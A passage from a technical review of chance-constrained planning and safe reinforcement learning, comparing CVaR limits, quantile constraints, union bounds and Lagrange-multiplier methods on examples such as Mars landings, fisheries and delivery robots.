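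In the third task, a one-legged robot jumps as far as possible over ground with uncertain friction, and a run fails if its foot slips. With an allowance of 5%, the robot slipped on 0.5% of runs and jumped 0.58 units. With an allowance of 50%, it slipped on 7.1% and jumped 0.69. With a plan based only on the average friction, it jumped 1.10 but slipped on half of the runs. The measured CVaR was clearly below zero at every allowance, so the plans were more conservative than the CVaR limit required. Some of the conservatism must therefore come from the small sample or from the solver, which may have stopped at a local solution.

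A CVaR constraint that holds on the samples may not hold for the true distribution, and *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) warns that the sampled version may not be a safe approximation. For the drone, the CVaR on fresh samples was between 0.00 and 0.04, so most plans slightly broke the CVaR limit, but they still met the probability limit because the gap between CVaR and value at risk was larger than the error. Lew and colleagues also prove that tightening the constraint by a small amount restores the guarantee with high confidence, given enough samples. They describe the required number of samples as conservative and rely on the fresh samples instead.

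### Estimating CVaR while learning

A CVaR estimate from N runs depends mainly on the worst δN of them. For a Gaussian Z, estimating the CVaR to a given accuracy takes about 6 times as many runs as estimating the mean when δ = 0.05, and about 140 times as many when δ = 0.001. If the tail is a power law with γ of 2 or less, the variance of the worst outcomes is infinite and the estimate improves more slowly as N grows.

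The estimate is also too low on average, because the formula takes the minimum over τ on the sampled runs. An optimiser makes this worse by favouring policies whose worst runs happened to be mild. Deo and Murthy show a similar effect for the violation probability. With 1,000 samples, their optimised decisions missed the target whenever the allowed probability was below 1%, even though a 1% tail should contain about ten samples.

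*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) notes that methods that estimate the gradient of CVaR directly often need a lot of computation or very many runs. Its method learns a distributional critic instead. A critic is a function, usually a neural network, that predicts the total still to come from a given state and action. A distributional critic predicts the whole distribution of that total, rather than only the average as an ordinary critic does, and the algorithm computes the CVaR from this distribution. Every run, including the safe ones, then helps to train the critic.

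*Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea in an algorithm called worst-case soft actor-critic. The algorithm limits the CVaR of the accumulated cost and adjusts a multiplier according to the critic's estimate, an update partly inspired by earlier work of Chow and colleagues. In one version, the critic learns a mean and a variance, and the algorithm applies the Gaussian formula. In the other, the critic learns the quantiles of the cost, and the algorithm averages a sample of those in the tail.

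A toy problem shows the weakness of the Gaussian version. A simulated spy chooses how much risk to take on each of a series of missions, and each mission adds to the total cost. When the total was a sum over 100 missions, it was close to Gaussian, and both the Gaussian and quantile versions met the limit. When some spies retired early, the distribution of the total had two peaks. The Gaussian version met the limit only when it averaged over the worst 70% of runs or more, and it exceeded the limit by more as that fraction shrank. The quantile version met the limit at every fraction tested, but at small fractions it became more pessimistic and varied more between repetitions.

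Yang and colleagues then tested both versions on simulated robots. In PointGoal, a robot steers around hazards, and in CarButton, a car has to press the correct button while avoiding moving objects. Each unsafe interaction adds 1 to a run's cost, and a run lasts up to 1,000 steps. The average cost over the worst half of runs had to stay below 25.

| | PointGoal: return | PointGoal: cost, worst half | CarButton: return | CarButton: cost, worst half |
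|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian critic | 19.5 | 38.3 | 7.1 | 63.0 |
| Quantile critic | 9.2 | 22.6 | 0.6 | 20.1 |
| Quantile critic, limit on the mean only | 15.5 | 28.7 | 1.4 | 32.3 |

With the Gaussian critic, the policy exceeded the limit on both tasks. The multiplier quickly settled at a small value, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that the critic underestimated the policy's risk. With the quantile critic, the policy met the limit, but its return on PointGoal was 40% lower than with a limit on the mean. Yang and colleagues give no proof of convergence.

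Even the successful policies fall far short of a trajectory chance constraint. Averaging over the worst half of runs means δ = 0.5, so the limit guarantees only that at most half of the runs have more than 25 unsafe interactions. On PointGoal, the quantile critic's policy averaged 20.8 unsafe interactions per run overall and 22.6 in the worst half, so the better half must have averaged 19. If a single unsafe interaction counts as failure, this policy is far from safe. The algorithm also discounts costs, so it rescales the threshold from 25 to about 2.5, assuming that costs are spread evenly over the run.

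Later work extends the approach to several constraints or several agents. Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, combine distributional critics with risk-averse constraints for robots that must meet several requirements, such as avoiding collisions and keeping their balance. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a multi-agent version of worst-case soft actor-critic, in which the agents share one cost critic but each has its own CVaR limit and multiplier. Applying a limit to each agent separately does not guarantee the same limit for the team, just as applying one to each time step does not guarantee it for the whole run.

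### Limiting the quantile itself

Limiting the value at risk directly avoids the CVaR gap, because this limit is equivalent to the original probability limit. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022) do this for the accumulated cost in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They derive an approximate gradient for the quantile, estimate the tail with a distributional critic and results from large deviation theory, and enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier. They report that the trained policies satisfied the limit on the probability of exceeding the budget.

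A designer who imposes a trajectory chance constraint in this way should use the quantile of the worst margin rather than that of the unsafe-step count K. The quantile of K is a whole number, so most small changes to the policy leave it unchanged. It is zero at the 95% level for both A and B, which does not show how close either policy is to the limit.

The quantile is not convex in the loss, but this matters little if the policy is a neural network, because the problem is then non-convex anyway. The quantile's gradient equals the gradient of the exceedance probability divided by the probability density at the quantile. If few runs end near the quantile, the algorithm divides by a small number that it can't estimate well. The quantile itself is no harder to estimate than CVaR. For a Gaussian Z and δ = 0.05, its standard error is about 15% smaller, and the estimate does not depend on how extreme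 the worst few runs are.

Constraining the quantile directly removes the safety margin that CVaR provides. If an algorithm tunes a policy until the estimated quantile from 1,000 runs is exactly zero, the true failure probability will be roughly 5%, give or take 0.7 percentage points, and about half of such policies will break the limit. If it tunes CVaR to zero instead and Z is Gaussian, the value at risk lies 0.42σ inside the boundary. This margin is about five times the standard error of a CVaR estimate from 1,000 runs, but only 1.2 times the standard error with 50 runs.

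## Finding the multiplier when the model is known

When the model is known, a planner can enforce a limit on an expected sum over time steps by using a multiplier, λ, to penalize violations. It finds the best policy for a given λ by dynamic programming and adjusts λ until that policy meets the limit.

*Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) uses this method to plan landings on Mars and the Moon. Space missions often have a required probability of success. For example, before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the Martian atmosphere, ground operators decided whether to correct the course by checking whether the probability of a safe landing was above 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity.

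### A price for every unsafe step

Ono and colleagues first replace p ≤ δ with the union-bound limit on the number of unsafe steps, E[K] ≤ δ, so the planner can add λ to the ordinary cost of each unsafe step. For any fixed λ, dynamic programming finds the policy with the lowest total, and a second backward pass gives that policy's summed risk, E[K]. Raising λ never raises the summed risk, so the planner can search for the right price:

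1. Find the cheapest policy with λ = 0. If its summed risk is at most δ, use it.
2. Find the lowest summed risk that any policy can achieve. If it exceeds δ, report that the problem has no solution.
3. Otherwise, find a price λ_L at which the summed risk is above δ and a higher price λ_U at which it is not.
4. Solve the problem at a price between them, and move λ_L or λ_U to that price, depending on whether the summed risk is above δ.
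5. Stop when the remaining error is small enough, and use the policy found at λ_U.

The policy from the λ_U end is guaranteed to have a summed risk within δ, and therefore a failure probability within δ. The search usually needs between 10 and 30 rounds of dynamic programming. Step 2 can reject a problem that has a solution, because a policy's summed risk may exceed δ even when its failure probability does not.

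The method also bounds its own error. At any price, the lowest value of the Lagrangian is a lower bound on the optimal cost J* of the problem with the summed limit. If the policy found at λ_U has cost J_U and summed risk R_U, that lowest value is J_U − λ_U(δ − R_U), so

J_U − J* ≤ λ_U × (δ − R_U).

The extra cost is therefore at most the multiplier times the unused part of the limit. This excludes the loss from the union bound, because J* is the best cost under the summed limit rather than under the original constraint.

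### Two sources of unused allowance

In one test, a vehicle had 50 steps to cross a 100-by-100 grid with five rectangular obstacles, while random disturbances pushed it off course. Ono and colleagues estimated the failure probability of each policy from 10,000 simulated runs.

| Allowance, δ | Summed risk, E[K] | Simulated failures | Unused because of the multiplier | Unused because of the union bound |
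|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.70% | 8.05% | 1.30 points | 0.65 points |
| 1% | 0.95% | 0.81% | 0.05 points | 0.14 points |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.06% | 0.01 points | 0.03 points |

The summed risk differs from the allowance δ either because no multiplier gives a summed risk of exactly δ or because the search for the multiplier stopped slightly early. The summed risk exceeds the failure rate because the union bound counts a run with several unsafe steps more than once.

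At the 10% level, the multiplier accounts for two-thirds of the unused allowance. The union bound seems to matter more at the smaller allowances, but the estimates there are rough because a failure rate of 0.06% is only six failures in 10,000 runs. The standard error is therefore 0.024 percentage points, almost as large as the gap of 0.03 points.

Ono and colleagues conclude that their method is only moderately conservative. That is fair for this task, but the task suits the union bound because a failed run at the 10% level had only 1.08 unsafe steps on average. The average was probably this low because the vehicle could move up to five cells per step and so leave an obstacle quickly. The bound was far looser in Li and colleagues' example of two masses on a spring.

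### A landing target that jumps

In the Mars example, a lander corrects its course in three stages. It can move its projected landing point by up to 3,000 m at the first stage, 20 m at the second and 6 m at the third, and each correction has a random error. The map covers a real 2 km by 2 km site at one-metre resolution, which gives four million states per stage. A landing fails if the ground is too steep or has obstacles such as rocks. The planner aims to minimize the distance the rover must then drive to visit a given number of the nine science targets, labelled A to I.

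| Allowance, δ | Price, λ (metres) | Summed risk | Best landing target | Reported cost | Largest possible extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 725.2 | 0.990% | near D | 637.81 m | 0.07 m |
| 0.1% | 801.0 | 0.0160% | near E | 644.82 m | 0.67 m |
| 0.01% | 910.5 | 0.0094% | near E | 645.54 m | 0.005 m |

The policy leaves 84% of its 0.1% risk allowance unused. Landing near D requires less driving than landing near E, but there are more obstacles. When the multiplier reaches about 800, the best target switches from D to E, and the summed risk drops from above 0.1% to about 0.016%. No multiplier gives a risk in between, so the algorithm picks one just above the switch. If only the final landing position can be unsafe, the sum has a single term and the union bound is exact, so all of the unused allowance is due to the multiplier.

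This large unused allowance adds very little to the drive. The error bound is 801 × (0.1% − 0.016%) = 0.67 m, about a thousandth of the drive's length. Ono and colleagues also tested the bound on a one-stage version of the problem, where they could check all four million possible targets. In 100 trials with randomly placed science targets, the gap from the optimum never exceeded the bound, and in 24 trials it was zero.

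The reported costs are probably lower bounds, not the costs of the policies. The lowest total of cost plus λ times summed risk can't fall as λ rises, but with the reported figures it falls from 644.99 at λ = 725 to 644.95 at λ = 801. The figures are consistent if they are minimum values of the Lagrangian, in which case the policies would cost 637.88 m, 645.49 m and 645.55 m.

### Mixing two policies

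A graph shows why no multiplier gives the missing risk levels. Each policy is a point, with its risk on the horizontal axis and its cost on the vertical axis. Minimising cost plus λ times risk means sliding a line of slope −λ upwards until it first touches a point. The line can only touch the lower edge of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make around all the points. If the best permitted policy lies above that edge, no multiplier gives it. The duality gap is the cost of the best permitted policy minus the height of the edge at risk δ. A gap can therefore remain even when a multiplier does give that policy, if the policy's risk is below δ.

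A mixed policy closes the gap. Before the run starts, the controller draws one of two policies at random and then follows it to the end. The risk and the cost of the mixture are both weighted averages, so its point lies on the straight line between the two original points. To reach the limit exactly, the controller should draw the riskier policy with probability

w = (δ − risk of the safer policy) / (risk of the riskier policy − risk of the safer policy).

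In the Mars example, suppose the controller mixes the policy found for 1%, which lands near D, with the one found for 0.1%, which lands near E. Then w = (0.100 − 0.016)/(0.990 − 0.016), or 8.6%. The mixture uses the whole 0.1% allowance and, with the corrected costs, shortens the expected drive by about 0.66 m of the available 0.67 m.

Few mission managers would accept this for the sake of 66 centimetres. If the draw selects D, they know that this landing has a 0.99% chance of failing, about ten times the allowance. The risk is within the limit only when judged before the draw. Mixing is easier to defend for a fleet that makes thousands of runs, where the average over runs is what matters.

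### Charging once per failed run

Mixing removes the loss from the multiplier but not the loss from the union bound, because the price still applies to every unsafe step. In their 2023 paper, Schmid and colleagues attach the price to the failure probability itself. They add one bit to the state, the safety flag b, which starts at 1 and follows the rule

b_{t+1} = b_t if s_{t+1} is safe, and b_{t+1} = 0 otherwise.

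Once the flag b is 0, it stays at 0, even if the system returns to the safe region. At the end of the run, b is 1 only if every state was safe, so its average is 1 − p. The planner can therefore add a penalty of λ once, at the end, if b is 0. This penalty depends only on the final state and its flag, so ordinary dynamic programming works again, and the Lagrangian is exactly J(π) + λ(p − δ).

The flag at most doubles the number of states, but the method is slightly faster than applying a penalty at each step. After a failure the penalty is fixed, so the best policy from then on minimizes the original objective and doesn't depend on λ. The planner computes that part once and, for each new value of λ, repeats the calculation only for states in which the run has not yet failed.

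Policies A and B show how much the form of the penalty matters. A fails on 4% of runs, with one unsafe step in each failed run, and B fails on 2%, with five unsafe steps in each.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected charge, λ per unsafe step | 0.04λ | 0.10λ |
| Expected charge, λ per failed run | 0.04λ | 0.02λ |

If both policies have the same ordinary cost, a planner that penalizes per step chooses A at every positive multiplier, although A fails twice as often. Raising the multiplier increases the cost advantage B needs to be chosen. With an allowance of 3%, B would meet the trajectory chance constraint, but a planner with only these two policies and the summed limit would find no solution.

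Schmid and colleagues give a similar example with three steps. The safest policy has a 10% chance of failing at the start and staying unsafe, and the other has a 20% chance of failing at the last step. With a penalty of λ for each unsafe step, the expected penalties are 0.3λ and 0.2λ, so the per-step penalty never selects the safest policy, however large λ is.

### When the duality gap is zero

Schmid and colleagues prove that strong duality holds with the safety flag and mixed policies, which means the duality gap is zero. This holds because mixing policies makes the lower edge of the graph above convex, so each point on the edge is optimal for some value of the multiplier. Two policies are always enough for the mixture, because the graph has only two dimensions.

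The result requires the set of actions to be closed and bounded, and costs and transition probabilities to vary continuously with the action. Problems with finitely many states and actions also qualify. The optimal multiplier must also be finite. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) guarantees this by requiring that some policy have finite cost and fail with probability strictly below δ.

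The strict inequality matters. Suppose that many policies come arbitrarily close to the required safety at a cost of 100, but the only one that reaches it costs 110. At any finite price, some policy close enough to the limit is cheaper overall than the one that meets it. When a policy does better than the limit requires, its margin gives an upper bound on the price:

λ ≤ (cost of the safest policy − cost of the cheapest policy) / (δ − failure probability of the safest policy).

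If the safest policy fails on 1% of runs and has a cost 20 higher than the lowest-cost policy, and δ = 0.05, the multiplier need not exceed 20/(0.05 − 0.01) = 500, so the search can start with the interval from 0 to 500. Each halving of the interval also halves the bound on the mixed policy's extra cost. The 2024 paper replaces the search with two linear programs, which give the exact optimum of a finite model after a finite amount of computation.

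Strong duality can fail for a planner that is not allowed to randomise, or for one that fixes its whole sequence of commands in advance, as many path planners do. Schmid and colleagues suggest in the 2023 paper that mixing several such sequences could restore strong duality.

*Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Patil, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) extends the single penalty to continuous-time systems. Its planner applies the penalty λ when the system first leaves the safe region, so it needs neither a union bound nor a choice of checking times. Strong duality again holds, under an assumption on the dynamics and the cost.

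The duality gap that Ono and colleagues discuss is between the problem with the summed limit and its dual. Mixing can close that gap without removing the union bound. Patil and colleagues attribute the duality gap in Ono and colleagues' method to the union bound, which is right only if one measures the gap from the optimum of the original problem.

### What the single charge saves

Schmid and colleagues compared a per-step penalty with a single penalty on a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed under random disturbances. They scored each policy by the vehicle's squared distance from a target point, summed over all steps. They adjusted both penalties until the vehicle stayed safe on 90% of runs. The total was 7,580 with the per-step penalty and 7,260 with the single penalty, about 4% less.

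The two policies differ most after a failure. With the per-step penalty, the vehicle leaves the unsafe region as fast as it can. With the single penalty, it continues through the region if that gives a better objective value, because the run has already failed. This is a reason to reject the single-penalty policy if the region is a crowd of people rather than an area where entry already means losing the vehicle.

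The saving grew when Schmid and colleagues moved the unsafe region to cover the lowest-cost states. At a required safety of 60%, the cost was 5,822 with the method of Ono and colleagues and 4,122 with the single charge, a saving of 29%. Both methods had the same safety requirement, but their measured safety differed, so part of the saving comes from the single charge using more of the allowed risk.

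Results for a required safety of 10% separate the two effects.

| Price charged for | How the planner checks the limit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each unsafe step | Summed risk | 4,113 |
| Each unsafe step | True failure probability | 3,330 |
| Each failed run | True failure probability | 1,522 |

Checking the true failure probability instead of the sum saves 783, and applying the penalty once per failed run instead of at each step saves another 1,808. So about 70% of the total saving comes from choosing a better policy and 30% from a more accurate check. A planner that measures its failure rate by simulation but keeps the per-step penalty would miss most of the gain in this example. But the example allows failure on 90% of runs, which few safety requirements do, and the difference was far smaller when 90% of runs had to be safe.

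In the third example, a manager sets the fishing effort over 100 time steps to maximise the total catch. The stock must stay at 13 units or more throughout, with probability at least 75%. Below that level it almost never recovers, even if fishing stops. A collapse halfway through therefore adds about 50 unsafe steps to the sum. The expected number of unsafe steps stays below 0.25 only if such collapses happen on at most 0.5% of runs. No policy meets this limit on the sum, so the method of Ono and colleagues reports that the problem has no solution, although some policies do keep the stock safe with 75% probability.

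To compare catches, Schmid and colleagues tuned the per-step penalty until the true safety was 75%. The catch was then 121.69 units, compared with 130.13 with the single penalty. The per-step penalty also changes when the stock collapses. A collapse near the end adds few unsafe steps, so the manager fishes cautiously for most of the period and then deliberately crashes the stock. With the single penalty, the manager fishes harder early on and takes whatever is left when a collapse already looks likely.

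### A price is not a limit

A fixed λ does not limit the failure probability. It only makes failure more expensive, and a policy may still fail often if failing saves enough. Suppose a delivery robot has two options. It can make the delivery, at a cost of 100 and with a 1% chance of failure, or stay where it is, which costs nothing but always counts as a failure. The total costs are

100 + 0.01λ for delivering, and λ for staying.

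At λ = 100, staying minimizes the penalized objective, and the robot fails on every run. Raising λ by 2%, to 102, makes delivering optimal and lowers the failure probability to 1%. If the price of electricity then doubles, the robot stays at λ = 102 as well. A designer who picks λ by hand or reuses a value from an earlier task therefore has no guarantee on the failure probability until someone computes it for the resulting policy.

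The search for λ restores the risk limit because it accepts a value only after computing the risk of the resulting policy and checking it against the limit. The guarantee comes from this check rather than from the size of λ. It also depends on the model. If the real disturbances are larger than the modelled ones, the computed risk is too low and the search stops at too small a λ.

The resulting limit applies to the average risk over all runs, judged before they start, and does not limit the risk later in a particular run. A controller whose run has gone badly may accept near-certain failure, as the fishery manager does, because the average still meets the limit.

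### Failing on purpose

When the allowed failure probability is 5%, the exact solution for the delivery robot is a mixed policy in which it stays put on a fraction w of runs. Its failure probability is then w + 0.01(1 − w), and setting this to 0.05 gives w = 4.04%. The expected cost falls from 100 to 95.96, but about four-fifths of the failures come from the robot deliberately staying put.

The underlying cause is an allowance that doesn't distinguish accidents from deliberate failures, combined with an objective that favors low-cost failures. In Patil and colleagues' version, costs stop when the system fails, so an early failure also avoids the cost of the rest of the run. The multiplier is not the underlying cause, because a planner that listed every mixed policy and picked the one with the lowest cost subject to p ≤ 0.05 would find the same solution without a multiplier.

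Applying a penalty at each step does not reliably prevent deliberate failure either, as the fishery example shows. Schmid and colleagues conclude in the 2023 paper that the exact constraint suits tasks that restart repeatedly from the same state and in which constraints no longer matter once the system has violated them.

As a remedy, Schmid and colleagues (2026) propose minimising only the cost of safe runs, reasoning that the battery use of a crashed quadcopter is irrelevant. In the one-step problem where the free action always fails and the action with cost 1 succeeds half the time, the planner can then choose the costly action every time. This makes half of the runs safe, although the requirement is only 25%.

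A planner that ignored failed runs could remove a high-cost run from the average by crashing it. Schmid and colleagues therefore let the planner also omit safe runs whose cost becomes too high. Omitted runs do not count towards the required share of safe runs, so crashing them brings no benefit. Several policies with different levels of safety can then be equally good, and a second optimisation picks the safest. Schmid and colleagues found no measurable ambiguity of this kind in the larger examples.

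The planner has to track the cost so far, so the state must include it as well as the safety flag. In the experiments, adding it multiplied the number of grid cells by 225, and solving the problem for one value of the multiplier took between 80 and 110 seconds. The grid also weakens the guarantee on a continuous system, because the true probability of staying safe can be below the computed value by an amount that grows with the number of steps and the size of the cells.

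Schmid and colleagues compared both objectives on a simulated robot that had to have a 60% probability of reaching a target within 15 steps without touching an obstacle. Each average comes from 1,000 simulated runs, and the cost is the distance the robot tried to drive.

| Layout | Successful runs, standard objective | Successful runs, safe-run objective | Failed runs, standard objective | Failed runs, safe-run objective |
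|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple obstacle | 16.38 | 16.23 | 0.96 | 6.85 |
| Obstacle with a slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 0.68 | 6.75 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Scattered balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 0.73 | 4.10 |

With the standard objective, failed runs have an average cost below 1 because the robot hardly leaves its starting point. It uses almost all of its allowed failures by giving up in this way, and takes a long, safe route on the other runs. In the layout with the slit, lowering the required safety only increased the number of runs on which the robot stayed put, and did not reduce the cost of successful deliveries.

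The safe-run objective lowered the cost of successful runs by 1% to 24%, depending on the layout. The average cost over all runs rose by 20% to 27% in three layouts and by 1% in the fourth, because the robot no longer saved energy by giving up. An operator who pays for every run would be worse off.

The outcome can still be very sensitive to the multiplier λ. In another layout with a narrow slit, raising λ from 16 to 20 moved the robot from the short route through the slit to the long route around it, and the success rate rose from 47% to 96%.

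The remedy also changes how the robot fails. A robot that stays at its starting point misses a delivery, while one that takes a short cut past an obstacle may hit it. These experiments count both as failures, so the safe-run objective can replace harmless failures with collisions. A designer who considers collisions worse should give them their own, smaller allowance.

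## Learning the multiplier from sampled runs

A planner with a known model can compute the risk of every policy it considers and stop at a multiplier λ whose policy meets the limit. A reinforcement learning algorithm has only sampled runs, so it has to estimate the risk, and it adjusts λ while the policy is still changing. Most algorithms do this with a primal-dual method, which alternates between improving the policy and updating λ.

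### The primal-dual loop

One round of the loop has four steps:

1. Collect a batch of runs with the current policy.
2. Compute Ĝ, the batch's estimate of the quantity under the limit, such as the fraction of runs that failed or the average number of unsafe steps.
3. Change the policy to lower J + λG, usually by one gradient step.
4. Set λ to max(0, λ + η(Ĝ − δ)) and return to step 1.

The multiplier λ rises when the estimate Ĝ exceeds the allowance δ and falls when Ĝ is below δ. A positive λ can stay steady on average only if Ĝ averages δ. The step size η determines how much one batch changes λ.

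### What the loop guarantees

During training, the loop limits only an average. The floor at zero can raise λ but never lower it, so each update adds at least η(Ĝ − δ). Starting from λ = 0 and adding up n updates gives

average of Ĝ over training ≤ δ + λ_n/(ηn),

where λ_n is the multiplier after n updates. With δ = 0.05 and η = 1, if λ has reached 100 after 1,000 updates, as many as 15% of the training runs may have failed. If λ is still 100 after 10,000 updates, the figure is 6%. The failures may all come early, so the loop is a poor choice for training on a real machine that a failure would destroy.

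This inequality holds no matter how badly the policy learns, but it is useful only if λ stops growing, which depends on step 3 working well. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* assumes that, after every change of λ, the learner finds a policy whose Lagrangian is within ε of the best possible. Under this assumption, the average failure probability over all the policies in training tends to at most δ, and their average performance falls short of the optimum by at most about η/2 + ε. The algorithm in the paper's experiments takes a single gradient step instead, so this guarantee does not cover it. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result under a similar assumption.

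Such theorems also show how long the loop may take. If the right value of λ is 100 and η = 2, about 2,500 updates are enough to reduce the error due to the starting value of λ to 1 unit of cost. The step size adds another unit of error. Under the assumption, each update involves solving a complete learning problem.

None of this guarantees anything about the last policy. In the delivery robot example, the robot can deliver, at a cost of 100 and with a 1% risk of failure, or stay put, which costs nothing but always fails. Suppose δ = 0.05 and the loop uses the exact failure probabilities. When λ is below about 101, the robot stays and λ rises by 0.95η per update. When λ is above that, the robot delivers and λ falls by 0.04η per update. The loop therefore settles into about 24 updates of delivering for each update of staying.

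The robot stays in 4.04% of the updates, the same proportion as in the optimal mixed policy, and the average failure probability is 5%. But every policy fails on either 1% or 100% of its runs. An engineer who stops training at an arbitrary moment and keeps the last policy has a 4% chance of getting the one that always fails. Saving all the policies and drawing one at random before each run would keep the average failure probability at 5%. Most engineers would rather test the final policy on fresh runs and reject it if it fails too often.

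### When failures are rare

Suppose that δ = 0.001, each batch has 100 runs, and the policy fails with probability exactly δ. About 90% of batches contain no failure, and each of these lowers λ by 0.001η. About 9% contain one failure, and each of these raises λ by 0.009η. As a result, λ drifts down for long stretches and then jumps, even though the policy's failure probability is δ throughout.

A policy that fails twice as often as permitted produces similar batches, 82% of which contain no failure. The upward drift in λ takes about 80 updates, or 8,000 runs, to reach twice the size of the random variation, and by then the policy has changed many times. A smaller η makes the jumps smaller but slows the correction in proportion.

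The updates are also lopsided, since one batch can raise λ by as much as 0.999η but lower it by at most 0.001η. If an untrained policy fails on every run for the first 50 updates, λ rises by about 50η, and undoing this takes about 50,000 updates without a single failure. Until then, the learner penalizes risk too heavily and produces policies that are safer than required. The multiplier updates cause this extra caution, so it would appear even if the constraint used the true failure probability instead of a conservative approximation.

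The floor at zero adds a smaller bias in the same direction. When λ is zero, a batch without failures leaves it there, but a batch with one failure raises it, so a policy that needs no penalty will sometimes receive one.

Larger batches reduce the noise, but an accurate estimate at this allowance would take about 100,000 runs per update. Substitutes that also use safe runs, such as those based on the worst margin, are less affected.

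### A price on each unsafe step

Paternain and colleagues attach the multiplier to the sum over time steps. Their learner then maximises an ordinary reward with a bonus of λ for each safe step, so any standard algorithm can carry out step 3. For tasks without a fixed end, they limit a discounted sum to γ^T δ, which guarantees the required safety only up to a chosen time T.

The listing for the stochastic version updates the multiplier with the wrong sign, raising λ when the policy is safer than required. The equation in the text is correct.

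In Paternain and colleagues' test, an agent crosses a square area to reach a goal while avoiding five obstacles. Each obstacle has its own constraint, with a required safety of 99.9%, and its own multiplier λ. After about 10,000 of 40,000 updates, the average measured safety was above 99.9% for all five, and the final policy was safer than required. They attribute the extra safety to their stochastic updates, which need not end exactly on the limit. The lopsided updates may also contribute, since λ has not finished falling if it is still positive when its constraint is met with a margin.

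The final multipliers ranged from 1.128, for a round obstacle that was easy to avoid, to 2.835, for a rectangle near the goal. When Paternain and colleagues fixed all five multipliers at 1.128, the agent did not reach the required safety. When they fixed all five at 2.835, the agent was safe but earned less reward. Removing the obstacle with the highest multiplier and retraining raised the reward more than removing any other obstacle, as the theory predicts.

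Each measurement used 500 evaluations of the policy. If an evaluation is one run, this is too few to confirm 99.9% safety, as it was for Mowbray and colleagues' batch process. The limits also apply to each obstacle separately, so even if all five limits hold, the agent could hit some obstacle on as many as 0.5% of runs.

### A price on the failure probability

*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* attaches λ to the failure probability itself, as Schmid and colleagues do when the model is known. The estimate in step 2 comes from a single run and is either 0 or 1. For step 3, the gradient of the failure probability is

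∇p = E[1[run fails] × Σ ∇log π(a_t | s_t)],

where the sum covers all the actions of the run. Each failure makes the actions that led to it less likely. The formula differs from the ordinary policy gradient in that every action shares responsibility for the outcome of the whole run, not just for what happens afterwards.

The paper writes the gradient with the indicator of a safe run rather than a failed one. The two versions have the same average apart from the sign, because the sum of ∇log π over a run averages zero across all runs, but their variances can be very different. At a failure probability of 0.1%, the safe-run version adds up random terms from 999 runs in 1,000, and these mostly cancel. If those terms are about as large on safe runs as on failed ones, the safe-run version has about a thousand times the variance. However, with 100 runs per batch, the failed-run version is exactly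 zero in about nine batches out of ten, because none of the runs fail.

A second formula in the paper uses a critic, which learns the probability of staying safe from the next step to the end. The formula weights each action by this prediction while the run remains safe, and by zero after a failure. These weights vary less than those in the first formula. The paper states that its proof leaves out the ∇log π terms, so a less noisy gradient is expected but not proved. The critic also has to learn about failure from the same few failed runs.

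The earlier *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* showed that a direct gradient of this kind can handle a continuous navigation task. Whether it is worth the trouble depends on how much the sum over time steps gives away, and the 2023 paper bounds this loss. A policy with p ≤ δ has at most Tδ expected unsafe steps, because a failed run has at most T. Relaxing the limit on E[K] from δ to Tδ would therefore admit every policy that meets the true constraint. If the learner can represent any randomised policy, each unit of relaxation saves at most λ, so

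extra cost of the union bound ≤ λ(T − 1)δ,

where λ is the best price per unsafe step. (This is the version for a run that starts in a safe state.) With T = 10, δ = 0.05 and λ = 20, the union bound costs at most 9. A learner that has used the sum can thus estimate from its own multiplier how much it might gain by switching. The bound shrinks with δ, unless λ grows as fast because safety becomes harder to achieve.

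### A price on the worst outcomes

Chow and colleagues, whose work helped to inspire worst-case soft actor-critic, attach the multiplier to the CVaR of the accumulated cost C or to the probability that C exceeds a budget. With CVaR, the learner has three things to adjust at once, since the Lagrangian

J(π) + λ(τ + E[max(C − τ, 0)]/δ − b)

contains the threshold τ as well as the policy and the multiplier. Their algorithm gives each its own learning rate. The threshold moves fastest, so that it can follow the tail of the current policy, and λ moves slowest, so that the policy has nearly settled before the price changes.

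The rare-failure problem also affects τ. At δ = 0.05, each run with a cost below τ lowers τ by one unit, and each run with a cost above it raises τ by 19. At δ = 0.001, the ratio is 1 to 999. Using three separated learning rates also slows training, because the slowest must be small compared with the other two.

### A test on car-following

*Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (Peng, Mu and colleagues, 2020) compares Paternain and colleagues' method with several alternatives on a simulated car. The car earns reward for driving fast and close behind another car, but must keep the gap above 2 m for all 80 steps of 0.1 seconds each.

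| Method | Safe runs, 90% required | Reward | Safe runs, 99.9% required | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' method | 90.28% | 50.2 | 99.88% | 44.0 |
| Union bound with learned multiplier | 99.72% | 31.8 | 99.43% | 29.9 |
| Union bound with predictive control | 99.41% | 43.5 | 99.95% | 42.2 |
| Fixed penalty weight of 20 | 100.00% | 43.1 | 100.00% | 43.1 |

When the required probability of safety was 90%, the policy trained with the learned multiplier left 97% of the allowed failure probability unused. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the union bound, but their results suggest that the bound is at most part of the explanation. When the requirement rose to 99.9%, the same method produced a less safe policy that violated the limit. Any policy that satisfies the union-bound constraint also satisfies the original one, so this policy evidently violated the constraint it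 was trained to meet. In both tests, a fixed penalty also gave a policy that was safer and earned more reward. The low reward therefore comes largely from poor learning.

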